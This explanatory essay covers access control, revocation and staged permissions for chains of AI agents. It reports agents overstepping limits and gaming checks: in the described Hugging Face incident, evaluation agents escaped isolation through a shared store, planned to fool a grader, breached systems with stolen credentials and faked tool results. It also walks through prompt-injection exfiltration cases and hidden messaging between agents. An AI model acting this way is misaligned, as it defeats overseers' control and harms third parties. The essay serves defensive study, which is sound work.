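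2. The bank and other services that accept the tokens learn of the withdrawal, or ask about it before each action.
3. The software that runs the agents halts their current work.
4. Somebody deals with actions already under way, such as a transfer that the bank has accepted but not yet sent.

Most of the avoidable delay comes at step 2. To save time, a service may check a token's signature and expiry time without asking the issuer whether the token has been revoked, so it will accept a revoked token until it expires. If C can send $2,000 every ten seconds, a thief who steals its token with ten minutes left can send $120,000.

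A chain of agents can lengthen the delay before a withdrawal takes effect. Suppose each exchange produces a new ten-minute token, and the token service checks the old token's signature but not whether anyone has withdrawn it. Each agent can then exchange its token just before it expires, so the last of three tokens can expire almost 30 minutes after the withdrawal. Applying attenuation to time prevents this, because no token can then expire later than the one it came from, and all of them expire within the original ten minutes. Macaroons already have this property, and the bank can cancel a whole family of them at once by rejecting their shared identifier.

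A related weakness is that authority can end during a long task. A might confirm at 9 a.m. that Dana may order payments, then work through three hundred invoices. If Dana changes jobs at noon, the afternoon's payments go out on authority she no longer has. The blogger jcmunera, writing about joint government guidance on agents, lists among the risks authorisation decisions that a system stores and doesn't recheck for each request. Checking before every payment prevents this but adds a lookup each time. The firm also has to decide whether C stops paying or pays unchecked when the token service is down.

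### Agents that outlive their supervisor

Stopping A doesn't necessarily stop B or C. They may be separate programs, on other machines or at another company, each with a token that is still valid. If only A had a record of which agents it started, shutting it down also removes the easiest way to find them. C then keeps working unsupervised, as an orphaned sub-agent.

One remedy is a lease, under which C may work only while it keeps renewing its permission, say every thirty seconds, with a service that tracks whether the parent task is still running. When a renewal fails, the policy enforcement point blocks C's next action, so stopping C doesn't depend on C's cooperation. Stopping a job halfway carries the same risk of a double payment as retrying it, so a stopped agent needs a record of what it had finished.

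Participants in NIST's workshop also said that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can reach many tools and connected services, and they asked for work on credential revocation and on containment based on what an agent is authorised to do, ExecutiveGov reports. With this kind of containment, the firm would cut off everything that acts under a particular grant, wherever it runs. Some participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That is a reason to shut agents down automatically, at least where a false alarm would only delay a payment.

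Poor tracing makes revocation less precise. If all the clerks' work runs through one service account, cancelling it stops every payment in the firm, so a manager may well hesitate to do it. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations which can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more of a system than necessary. A separate credential for each task would let the firm cancel one job and leave the rest running.

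Firms sometimes hold credentials that they cannot revoke. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode told some users of its hosted service that their keys for outside providers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had been exposed. The company said 1.4% of users were affected. Some users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to $1,700 in a single night. Only the provider that issued a key could revoke it, and the account holder, who might not know that the key had leaked, had to request this.

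### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents with highly capable agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate these agents on long tasks with little supervision, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they can also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

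Several of the agencies' recommendations fit delegation chains well. The agencies want tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are out of the agents' reach and complete enough to reconstruct what an agent did and which tools it called. They also want operators to keep records of calls that a control refused. For invoice 118, a refused attempt at $40,000 might be the earliest sign that somebody had compromised B. After an incident, operators should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, and revoke the credentials the agent accessed, which may include some it found in a file or mailbox as well as those it was given. Operators should also look for backdoors in code and hidden channels between agents, since either could outlast a shutdown.

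Two of the agencies' recommended practices are relevant to the auditor in Laws and colleagues' hop-by-hop study. One is to treat a monitored model's output as a possible attack on the monitor. The other is to have people verify key facts, with a cross-check by models from outside the original model's family. The auditor used the same model as the study's gpt-6.1-sol agents.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also advise operators to have a shutdown policy for when a monitor goes down or someone tampers with it, and to confirm that logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. National Law Review adds that operators should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

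The practices centre on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that undermine the operator's controls and that nobody, including an attacker, instructed. The agencies count actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, so the thief's $40,000 payment wouldn't qualify, but a test assistant granting access on its own initiative might. The distinction is useful for research into why agents misbehave, but it is hard to apply at the start of an investigation. According to the article that Lebanon24 relays, an agent's intent is usually unknown at that point, when the investigator has only an identity, its permissions and a list of actions. A firm would be wise to revoke access before classifying the incident, since C's credential is equally dangerous in either case.

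Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, makes a different complaint, arguing that the agencies concentrate on the organisation running the agent and leave victims dangerously exposed. This is partly unfair, because the agencies do ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with their responders. But the practices are voluntary, and they rely on the operator to notice the incident and work out whom it affected. Until the notice arrives, a victim may see only valid requests from a known customer. The victim can cancel any credentials it issued, but it can't pause the agent or read the operator's logs.

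## Risks that appear only across groups of agents and organisations

A policy check that examines one agent's action at a time can miss dangers that arise from how agents are combined. Suppose a firm answers customers with three agents. The first reads incoming email, the second looks up customer records and the third sends replies. Anyone can email the firm, so the first agent will eventually read hostile text, but it can't open records or send anything. The second never reads outside email, and the third can't open records. If an orchestrator passes results between them, a stranger can email a request for a customer's home address, and the agents can look it up and send it to him without any of them exceeding its permissions.

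### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Besides sending email, an agent can leak stolen text by including it in the web address of an image that a tool loads or a link that a user clicks. Willison notes that software companies promptly fixed almost all the attacks researchers found in their products, usually by closing the outward channel. But nobody does this for users who connect tools from several makers, as MCP encourages them to do.

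Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the source of the two-out-of-three rule mentioned earlier, builds on the trifecta but widens the third property to include changing things, such as making a payment. The limit applies "within a session", meaning until the agent starts again with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. An agent can also change which of the properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then open internal systems, provided that it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

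In a comment on *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things isn't safe even if it can't access private data. For instance, if an agent reads public comments and edits the firm's website, an attacker could get it to deface the site. Meta concedes that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

As with the invoice agents, splitting the job lets each customer-service agent follow the rule while the group breaks it. The session limit doesn't prevent this. Each sub-agent normally has its own context, so on a literal reading every handoff starts a new session and resets the count. But a new context doesn't help much if its first message is based on a stranger's email.

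The count therefore has to cover the connected group. Let π(i) be the set of properties that agent i has, and count two agents as connected if anything one produces can enter the other's context, whether through a message, a shared file or a calendar entry. The rule for single agents requires |π(i)| ≤ 2 for every i. The rule for groups requires

|π(1) ∪ π(2) ∪ … ∪ π(n)| ≤ 2

for every connected group of n agents. The customer-service agents pass the first test with a count of 1 each and fail the second with a count of 3.

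Applying the group rule strictly would forbid most useful systems, because a firm's agents usually share a file system or a calendar. But the direction of each connection also matters. The theft works only if the stranger's text influences which record the second agent opens and that record then reaches the third agent. The firm can block either step. It could also let the third agent write only to the address on file for the customer whose record it holds, so that any email the stranger triggers goes to that customer instead of to him. This fits Meta's advice to interrupt the path from untrusted input through sensitive data to an outside effect.

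### A sub-agent as the way out

Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes how the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such a path in Antigravity, Google's coding program. A web page contained instructions in type one pixel high. These instructions led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's files. Gemini then sent the data out by having a browser sub-agent, whose job was to open web pages, visit a malicious site.

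*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes tests of a similar combination, in which an orchestrator directs one agent that queries a database and another that sends notifications. The researchers also tested a larger group with report-writing and scheduling agents, the orchestrator with only the database agent, and the database agent alone. One model, gpt-4.1-mini, was vulnerable in all four arrangements. Most other models followed no consistent pattern, so a model that did well alone could do badly in a group, and the reverse. The two smaller arrangements had no notification agent, so the attacker's goal there was to copy private data into a public database, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, testing each agent separately doesn't establish that the group is secure.

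### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker may be able to obtain sensitive information without planting any instructions, by asking several agents for facts that seem harmless on their own. In the experiment in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), one agent can match customer numbers with names, and another can match them with products. Neither table is sensitive, but together they reveal who bought what.

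*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, distinguishes composition, where a secret can be deduced only by combining several answers, from inference, where a single answer is enough. The survey also cites a benchmark in which leading agents, while doing legitimate shared work, leaked much of the private information they held.

Narrower permissions don't stop an asker from piecing together sensitive information from several agents, since each agent was entitled to give its answer. The risk depends on what the asker has already learned from the others. Inside one firm, a shared record of questions and answers could show this, but it would be another store of sensitive data to protect. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* proposes two other defences. Each agent can reason about what the asker may be trying to find out, or the agents can confer and vote on whether to block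 a risky question. Both depend on a model's judgement. Voting also requires agents to tell one another about the question, which is awkward when they belong to different companies.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents combined their abilities without any outsider planning it. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate sandbox, an environment that software seals off from other systems. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

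The sandboxes all fetched software packages from one shared store. The permissions needed to install a package also let an agent leave entries in the store that other agents could read, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. On the evening of 8 July one agent used such an entry to ask for help with a task it couldn't solve. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

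Many of these agents had a task that was probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon found another way to produce the right answers. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained that way, so they began looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such grader, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

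The search became surprisingly organised. METR estimates that one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and recipients passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

The agents then searched Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for clues about the grader. They found users' credentials exposed on the internet and discovered flaws in the company's systems. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack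 began, more than 90% joined it. METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their task.

### Isolation that nobody had checked

Giving each agent its own sandbox does not by itself isolate the agents from each other. Two agents are isolated only if neither can write to anything the other can read. A single shared store that every agent can write to therefore connects every pair, which for 1,200 agents means 719,400 pairs. Testing one sandbox would not have exposed this, because the message board needed a second agent to read the first one's note.

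The agents' first steps towards coordination were within their permissions. In a training run in May, agents left notes for each other in the package store using a credential that OpenAI had given them all, without exploiting any vulnerability. In the July attack, however, the agents used other people's credentials and broke through security controls. The incident is therefore good evidence that permitted actions can together create a communication channel that nobody approved, but weaker evidence that permitted actions alone can result in a break-in.

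OpenAI had several chances to intervene, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises its report as an account of missed and neglected warnings. On 27 June responders traced suspicious traffic to agents that were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July the volume of activity brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it and removed the shared credential from new work. It let the evaluations resume on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

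The research model that drove most of the attack had been in training while the earlier message board existed. OpenAI believes that the model learned to cooperate through an official tool, began doing the same through unofficial channels, and was then rewarded for this in some of its training. If so, the model is still likely to use the next channel it finds after one is closed.

### What one test can't show about ordinary use

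OpenAI ran its agents under conditions that an agent paying invoices for an hour would not face. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the most the models could do. It had given some agents far more computation than its products allow. It had also unintentionally set impossible tasks, and agents could be more likely to join the message board the harder the task was and the longer they worked.

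OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The company is judging its own safeguards, and the figure doesn't show how a connected group would behave. If one agent in a thousand finds a way out and posts it where the rest can read it, the other 999 no longer have to find one. The safeguards could then reduce the number of agents that join in by much less than they reduce the number that would start on their own.

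The problem extends beyond one unreleased model. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, although they ran it without its usual cyber safeguards. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. It didn't investigate how common they are because its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

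METR's account has other limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and METR can't rule out that this model misled them about the behaviour of agents like itself. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, but investigators can't assume that even the operator's log is accurate when agents can reach the software that produces it.

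### Who can inspect, refuse and stop

How much anyone can do about a group of agents depends on who owns them. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The table applies the tiers to three practical questions.

| Tier | Who can inspect an agent | Who can refuse its requests | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | That organisation, at any handoff | That organisation |
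| Several organisations share rules | Its owner, and others as far as the rules provide | Each organisation, for its own systems | Its owner; a shared platform can exclude it |
| Open environment | Its owner | Each party, for its own systems | Its owner, if anyone can find out who that is |

In the first tier, an organisation can trust an agent because it knows where the agent came from. In the second, the shared framework provides assurance about the participants, but their interests may conflict. If Dana's employer buys supplies through a marketplace, the seller's agent may follow every rule and still have a reason to hide a cheaper offer. In an open environment, an agent has to verify what a stranger tells it or not use the information.

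A firm moves between tiers when it changes where it uses its agents, however simple they are. If an agent that reads invoices starts negotiating with agents from unknown suppliers, it has entered the open tier, and the firm still faces the risks of the first two tiers.

The attack on Hugging Face began in the first tier. OpenAI governed every agent and could have stopped them all, but it didn't connect them with the break-in until 20 July, a week after the main attack ended. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but it couldn't read their logs or shut them down because they weren't its agents. For a week, neither company knew enough to connect Hugging Face's reason for stopping the agents with OpenAI's ability to do so.

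Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, comes close to the open tier. People connect their own agents, which read and answer one another's posts. The site has some of the powers of a shared platform, such as deleting posts and closing accounts, but it can't switch off an agent that runs on somebody else's computer or search that agent's memory. If a post with planted instructions spread across the site, deleting it wouldn't remove the copies that agents had already saved. Each owner could remove the copy from their own agent's memory, but would first have to know that the agent had read the post.

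For environments like this, Reid and colleagues suggest voluntary standards and public infrastructure, which could include identity registries and reputation systems. These measures help a careful owner decide whom to deal with, but they don't give anyone the power to stop the group.

### The price of security

Schroeder de Witt treats these problems as a research field of its own, multi-agent security, and divides it into five areas:

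- threats that arise or grow when agents interact, directly or through something they share;
- ways to prevent, detect and govern them;
- trade-offs between security, performance and coordination;
- protocols and environments in which agents can cooperate safely;
- the points where groups of agents meet people and institutions.

Some threats are hard to see even for an overseer who reads everything. Agents might hide messages inside ordinary-looking text (steganography) or divide an attack into steps that each look innocent. Cryptography offers partial solutions. For example, several parties can compute a joint result without revealing their private data, or one party can prove a claim without disclosing the evidence. But Schroeder de Witt notes that such proofs don't yet scale to the largest language models.

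He calls the trade-offs fundamental, while acknowledging that their terms are still unknown for agents that communicate freely in natural language. There is a simple reason to expect some cost. Let S be everything a group of agents can do, S′ the smaller set that remains after a security rule, and U a measure of how well the group does its job. Since S′ ⊆ S,

max U over S′ ≤ max U over S.

The agents don't reliably choose the best option, so the rule can improve the result they reach if it removes bad ones, even though it can't improve the best result available.

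The evidence so far is mixed. Muruaga's controls reduced the share of banking tasks that agents completed, as the claim predicts. In the ExploitGym test, however, OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do alone, and the agents spoiled the measurement by pooling their answers. A separate package store for each sandbox would have made the test both safer and more accurate, though more expensive to run. Security seems to reduce performance most where the job needs the connection that a rule would cut, such as when an agent has to pay an invoice from a stranger.

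### How much of this is ordinary security

Most of these failures are arguably familiar faults in isolation and access control, and firms need to apply what they already know. OpenAI partly agrees. Its report says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication matter as much as ever. Reid and colleagues likewise note that organisations have long divided duties among people they don't fully trust, but they see something new in the speed of agents, in flaws that thousands of identical copies share, and in messages that people may no longer be able to follow.

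The sceptic is mostly right about the customer-service agents and Antigravity. Prompt injection is specific to language models, but the remedy is to control where data can go, which engineers did long before agents existed. This is difficult with multiple agents because engineers have to draw the boundary around the whole group, and someone may later add another agent.

Access control offers less protection when answers that are harmless individually reveal sensitive information together. Database designers have known about this problem for decades, but checking each request separately has never solved it. Agents probably make it worse because they answer a much wider range of questions than a fixed database form does.

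Ordinary security faults only partly explain the attack on Hugging Face. These faults included a shared credential, a store that every agent could write to, and an alert that led to no shutdown. Proper separation would have prevented the agents from using the store as a message board. But OpenAI repaired several of the faults in early July, and the agents found another way to communicate within two days. Access control also doesn't explain why nearly all the agents on the board joined the attack. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) as of security.

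Access control is not a sufficient safeguard in open environments, because nobody controls access for all the agents. On Moltbook, each owner can restrict their own agent, but nobody can restrict them all, which is a consequence of the environment being open rather than an oversight. Access control also wouldn't prevent secret collusion, since agents can hide messages in text they are already permitted to send. For now, the evidence for this risk comes from research demonstrations. In the transcripts METR examined, the agents' stated reason for tampering with records was always to fool the automated grader, never to hide from people.

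## Stages of permission, from reading to acting alone

Dana's employer can't wait for researchers to rule out secret collusion before it decides whether agent C may pay an invoice. The usual compromise is staged permission, which extends C's authority a step at a time as C meets stated conditions. If Pₖ is the set of things C may do at stage k, the stages normally nest:

P₀ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ …

Here "pay with Dana's approval" and "pay without asking" count as different actions, so a stage can change how closely a person supervises C as well as what C can access.

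One reason to extend an agent's permissions in stages is that nobody can fully certify an agent in advance. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever try to exceed its permissions. The proof uses an agent instructed to simulate another program and delete everything if that program ever stops. A general method for telling whether such agents are safe would also tell whether any given program stops, and no method can do that for all programs.

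A policy enforcement point can refuse the deletion when the request arrives, without predicting whether an agent will attempt it, so Shi and colleagues go too far in concluding that fixed permissions can't govern agents. The proof is about all possible agents, so it doesn't rule out proofs about a particular one. But for a system as complicated as C, a firm will in practice have to rely on tests and experience.

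### Least privilege and autonomy levels

Staged permission is different from least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the authority its current task needs. For invoice 118, C gets a token under least privilege to pay one supplier $1,240 once, however long C has been in service. C's stage determines whether it may use that token without asking Dana. If N is what the task needs, C's authority at any moment should be N ∩ Pₖ. A promotion enlarges Pₖ but doesn't change N. A firm confuses the two if it rewards a good year by raising the standing limit on C's bank credential, because C then holds authority that no current invoice requires.

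Autonomy levels describe something else again, the role a person keeps while the agent works. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and suggests actions | Plans the work and makes the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
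| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice | Can comment, pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone throughout | Can read the logs and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that they don't have to choose a higher level for a more capable agent. As an example, they describe one research agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request. An agent's autonomy can also differ from the range of things its tools let it do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may stop to ask before every step.

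Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the request, which may be another agent. When A calls C, C could therefore operate at Level 4 with A as its approver, and no person would see the payment. A firm that applies these levels to a delegation chain and wants human approval has to add that requirement explicitly.

The framework describes the levels but gives no rule for when an agent should move from one to the next. The nearest thing to a rule is a proposed "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If any of these changes, the certificate lapses and the agent loses its level, but the proposal doesn't include criteria for earning a higher one.

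Feng and colleagues also sketch a test for finding an agent's current level. Evaluators first run the agent without help and place it at Level 5 if it reaches a pass mark on every main task. Otherwise, they increase human help until it passes. The result depends on competence as well as design, since an agent built to work alone gets a lower level if it often fails. The test is also a poor basis for promoting C unless it includes doctored invoices.

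### What a stage can change

A firm can extend C's authority in several directions, and the order matters more than the number of stages.

| What changes | Earlier stage | Later stage |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read invoices | Send payments |
| Resource | One supplier's records | The whole supplier register |
| Amount | $500 per invoice | $2,000 per invoice |
| Reversibility | The firm holds each payment for a day | Payments leave at once |
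| Task phase | Gather facts and propose a plan | Carry out the plan |
| Counterparty | Suppliers the firm has paid before | Any registered supplier |
| Calling other agents | None | Named agents inside the firm |

Another way to extend permissions gradually is to widen the hours when agents may run. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC suggests running experiments in office hours at first, when people are around to watch, and moving to nights and weekends after the controls have proved effective.

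With three settings for each of the seven rows, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 possible combinations, and any real ladder uses only a few of them. Some combinations can't be ranked against each other. For example, a $500 limit for any registered supplier and a $2,000 limit for long-standing ones each allow payments the other forbids. A label such as "trust level 3" therefore means very little unless somebody writes out what it permits. It also helps to change one setting at a time, because if the firm raises the payment limit and admits new suppliers in the same week, it won't know which change caused any trouble that follows.

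Reversibility deserves particular attention because a task can sound harmless and still require an action that nobody can undo. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the user had asked for, but it harmed the other customer, the user hadn't explicitly approved it, and the agent couldn't reverse it. The firm should therefore list the actions C may take, because permission to do "low-risk tasks" is too loose.

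The right to call other agents differs from other permissions because the called agents have their own stages of permission. Suppose C can pay unattended and consults a new currency agent that the firm is still trying out. Attenuation prevents the new agent from paying anybody, but its exchange rate still determines how much C sends. C should therefore pay unattended only if the firm has approved unattended use of every agent whose output determines the payment.

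### Scoring the risk of an action

To put stages in order, a firm needs a way to compare actions. Shi and colleagues propose scoring each one by its worst feature:

R = max(r_conf, r_rev, r_scope)

The three scores measure how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to reverse and how far its effects spread. Shi and colleagues then divide a trust score T by R. T is the product of five factors: the reliability of the information's source, the model's certainty, the consistency of its reasoning, the trustworthiness of the tool and the safety of what the tool returns. The agent acts if T/R is high, a person decides if it's in the middle range, and the system refuses if it's low.

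Shi and colleagues illustrate the formula with the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent reportedly caused WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts in December 2025. The agent had been tapping the screen at superhuman speed to buy tickets. The users had given it control of the screen, so a fixed permission check would have let it continue. Shi and colleagues assign a trust score of 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and a risk score of 0.9, which gives a ratio of 0.2, below the required 1.2. Under the formula, the agent would have had to fall back to assisting the user. They chose these scores after the event, so the example doesn't test the method.

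The advantage of taking the maximum is that low scores can't hide a high one. If reading the payroll scores 0.9 for confidentiality and 0.1 for each of the other two, the average is about 0.37, which looks mild, but the maximum is 0.9.

But the maximum ignores everything except the worst score. An action that scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 gets the same result as one that scores 0.6 on all three, although the second is plainly worse. One alternative is

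R′ = 1 − (1 − r_conf)(1 − r_rev)(1 − r_scope),

which is never lower than the maximum and rises with each added danger. It gives 0.68 for the first action and 0.94 for the second. This formula would be exact if the scores were independent probabilities of harm. They aren't, so it's only a rough improvement.

The maximum also puts too many actions at the top of the scale. Shi and colleagues give sending an email the highest score for irreversibility, so sending a thank-you note gets the same risk score as deleting the security logs. Because trust never exceeds 1, an agent that needs a ratio of 1.2 can't act alone on anything with a risk above about 0.83. Buying tickets at human speed has a risk of 0.9, so even a perfectly trusted agent would reach a ratio of only 1.11 and fail. This limit may be right for dangerous actions, but it would be absurd to apply it to a thank-you note.

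A ladder works better with a separate limit for each kind of harm. Requiring R ≤ c means all three scores must be at most c, which assumes that 0.6 for a leak is as bad as 0.6 for a payment that can't be recalled. Separate limits avoid that assumption. The firm could allow C to pay unattended if the payment reveals no confidential data, stays under $500 and goes to a single supplier. It would also need a limit on the total, because scoring each action separately gives the twentieth false invoice the same score as the first.

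Shi and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of R so that a low estimate can't make a disastrous action look safe. But likelihood still enters through the trust score, because source reliability and model certainty are partly estimates of how likely the action is to be wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) instead recommends rating actions explicitly by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For C, it makes sense to set the limits by impact and use likelihood to decide how many payments to check.

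### A separate stage for each skill

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, supply the rules for moving between levels that Feng and colleagues leave out. (Both work for the company Pheo.) An agent has a separate tier for each skill, so C could pay invoices alone while a person still approves its refunds. There are four tiers:

- At the observation tier, the agent watches people work and produces nothing.
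- In the sandbox, it writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them.
- At the draft tier, its outputs are ready for use, but a person approves each before it takes effect.
- At the autonomous tier, it acts under continuous monitoring, and a person deals with exceptions.

Moving from observation to the sandbox takes only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. For later promotions, Weber and Taneja divide the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and calculate ρ(W), the share of outputs in window W that needed a correction. The agent moves up from window t only if it satisfies these conditions:

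1. ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), so it needed fewer corrections than three windows earlier.
2. ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ, where τ is a fixed maximum.
3. If the firm has a validated way to score quality, a set share of the outputs reach the pass mark.
4. A person authorises the promotion, and the system records it.

Suppose each window contains 100 draft payments and τ is 2%. If Dana corrects 8, 5, 3 and then 1 in successive windows, C meets the first two conditions, since 1% is below both 8% and 2%. But if C is flawless from the start and Dana corrects none, C never meets the first condition, because zero isn't less than zero, and so it can never advance. An agent whose correction rate holds steady at 1% can advance only when chance makes one window better than an earlier one. The firm could fix this by requiring C to be "no worse" than before, or by dropping the first condition and relying on the second.

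The agent is demoted automatically when its correction rate passes a separate threshold or its inputs differ too much from those it has seen before, and it must then earn promotion again with fresh authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion when the agent handles payments, because a mistaken demotion causes some delay, while a mistaken promotion can cost money. But the correction rate can fall at the autonomous tier simply because Dana no longer checks most payments, and Weber and Taneja acknowledge that even a reviewer who sees everything may stop paying attention.

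Separate tiers keep success at one skill from counting towards another, but the same model and memory usually serve all the skills. A false supplier note that C saved while handling refunds could therefore affect its payments too. The system can also retrain the agent's model on the corrections it collects. It rejects an update that lowers measured quality, but the promotion rule has no condition for a changed model. Feng and colleagues' certificates are stricter because a new model would have to qualify again.

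Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of written advice. No agent earned or lost a tier, so it didn't test the promotion rules. A Qwen model wrote professional advice in response to 40 to 60 prompts in each part of the experiment, and a Gemma model graded it on six qualities. The average grade rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 after the source material was turned into guidance on method and style. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average fell only to 0.930, but the grade for practical usefulness fell to 0.770. Combining several candidate answers raised these to 0.957 and 0.905. This is a good reason to track each quality separately, because the average hid most of the decline in usefulness. But the pilot has no confidence intervals, and a model did all the grading.

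### A ladder for agent C

A ladder for C might have five stages. Dana's own limit of $2,000 and the restriction to registered suppliers apply throughout.

| Stage | What C may do | Dana's part | Invoice 118, for $1,240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read invoices and past payments | Pays every invoice | Dana pays it |
| Draft | Fill in payment orders but not send them | Checks and sends each one | C fills in the order and Dana sends it |
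| Pay after approval | Send a payment that Dana has approved | Approves each one | C pays after she approves |
| Pay small invoices | Pay invoices under $500 unattended | Approves the rest | C still needs her approval |
| Pay up to Dana's limit | Pay any invoice she could pay | Reviews payments afterwards | C pays and she reviews it later |

The draft and approval stages look alike to Dana, who clicks a button in both, but C has no bank credential at the draft stage. An attacker who takes over C at that stage can only try to mislead her. At the approval stage C can send money, so safety depends on the policy enforcement point checking that the payment matches what she approved. If her approval covers "invoice 118" without specifying the payee and the amount, C could change either after she clicks.

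Money first moves without a person seeing it when C starts paying small invoices. The $500 limit makes that step look safer than it may be, because the possible loss before anyone notices is roughly

limit per payment × payments per day × days until review.

If C can make 20 payments a day and Dana reviews them every five working days, the exposure is nearly $50,000, the same as the old limit on C's credential. At the last stage, with a $2,000 limit and daily review, it's $40,000. That makes the higher stage safer, so the definition of each stage should include the review interval. Review after payment also does little good if the bank can't recall the money. Holding each payment for a day and reviewing it before release would be much more useful, and few suppliers would mind.

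The $500 limit should apply to the whole invoice, so that C can't get under it by splitting invoice 118 into smaller payments. C also needs a daily cap.

Promoting C also removes a check on B. While Dana approved every payment, she had a chance to catch amounts B had misread and instructions it had repeated from a PDF. After the promotion, no person sees B's output for small invoices before it reaches the bank, although the firm never reassessed B. The firm should therefore assess the whole chain before promoting C, and again if it replaces B.

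Firms also need to plan for demotion. If C drops back to the approval stage on a day with 200 invoices, someone has to approve them all. A firm that has moved its clerks to other work will be tempted to leave C where it is, even when the rule requires demotion.

### What the agencies recommend

In May 2026, cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The paper recommends "progressive deployment", which means increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to roll them back. This is meant to limit the initial risk until operators and users understand the agent's limitations.

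The guidance sets no standard for how much evidence justifies moving an agent to the next stage, but it does limit how far an agent's permissions can extend. Organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and require a person's approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. Under this advice, C might reach the last stage for buying routine supplies, but it should never pay a property deposit without a person's approval, however good its record.

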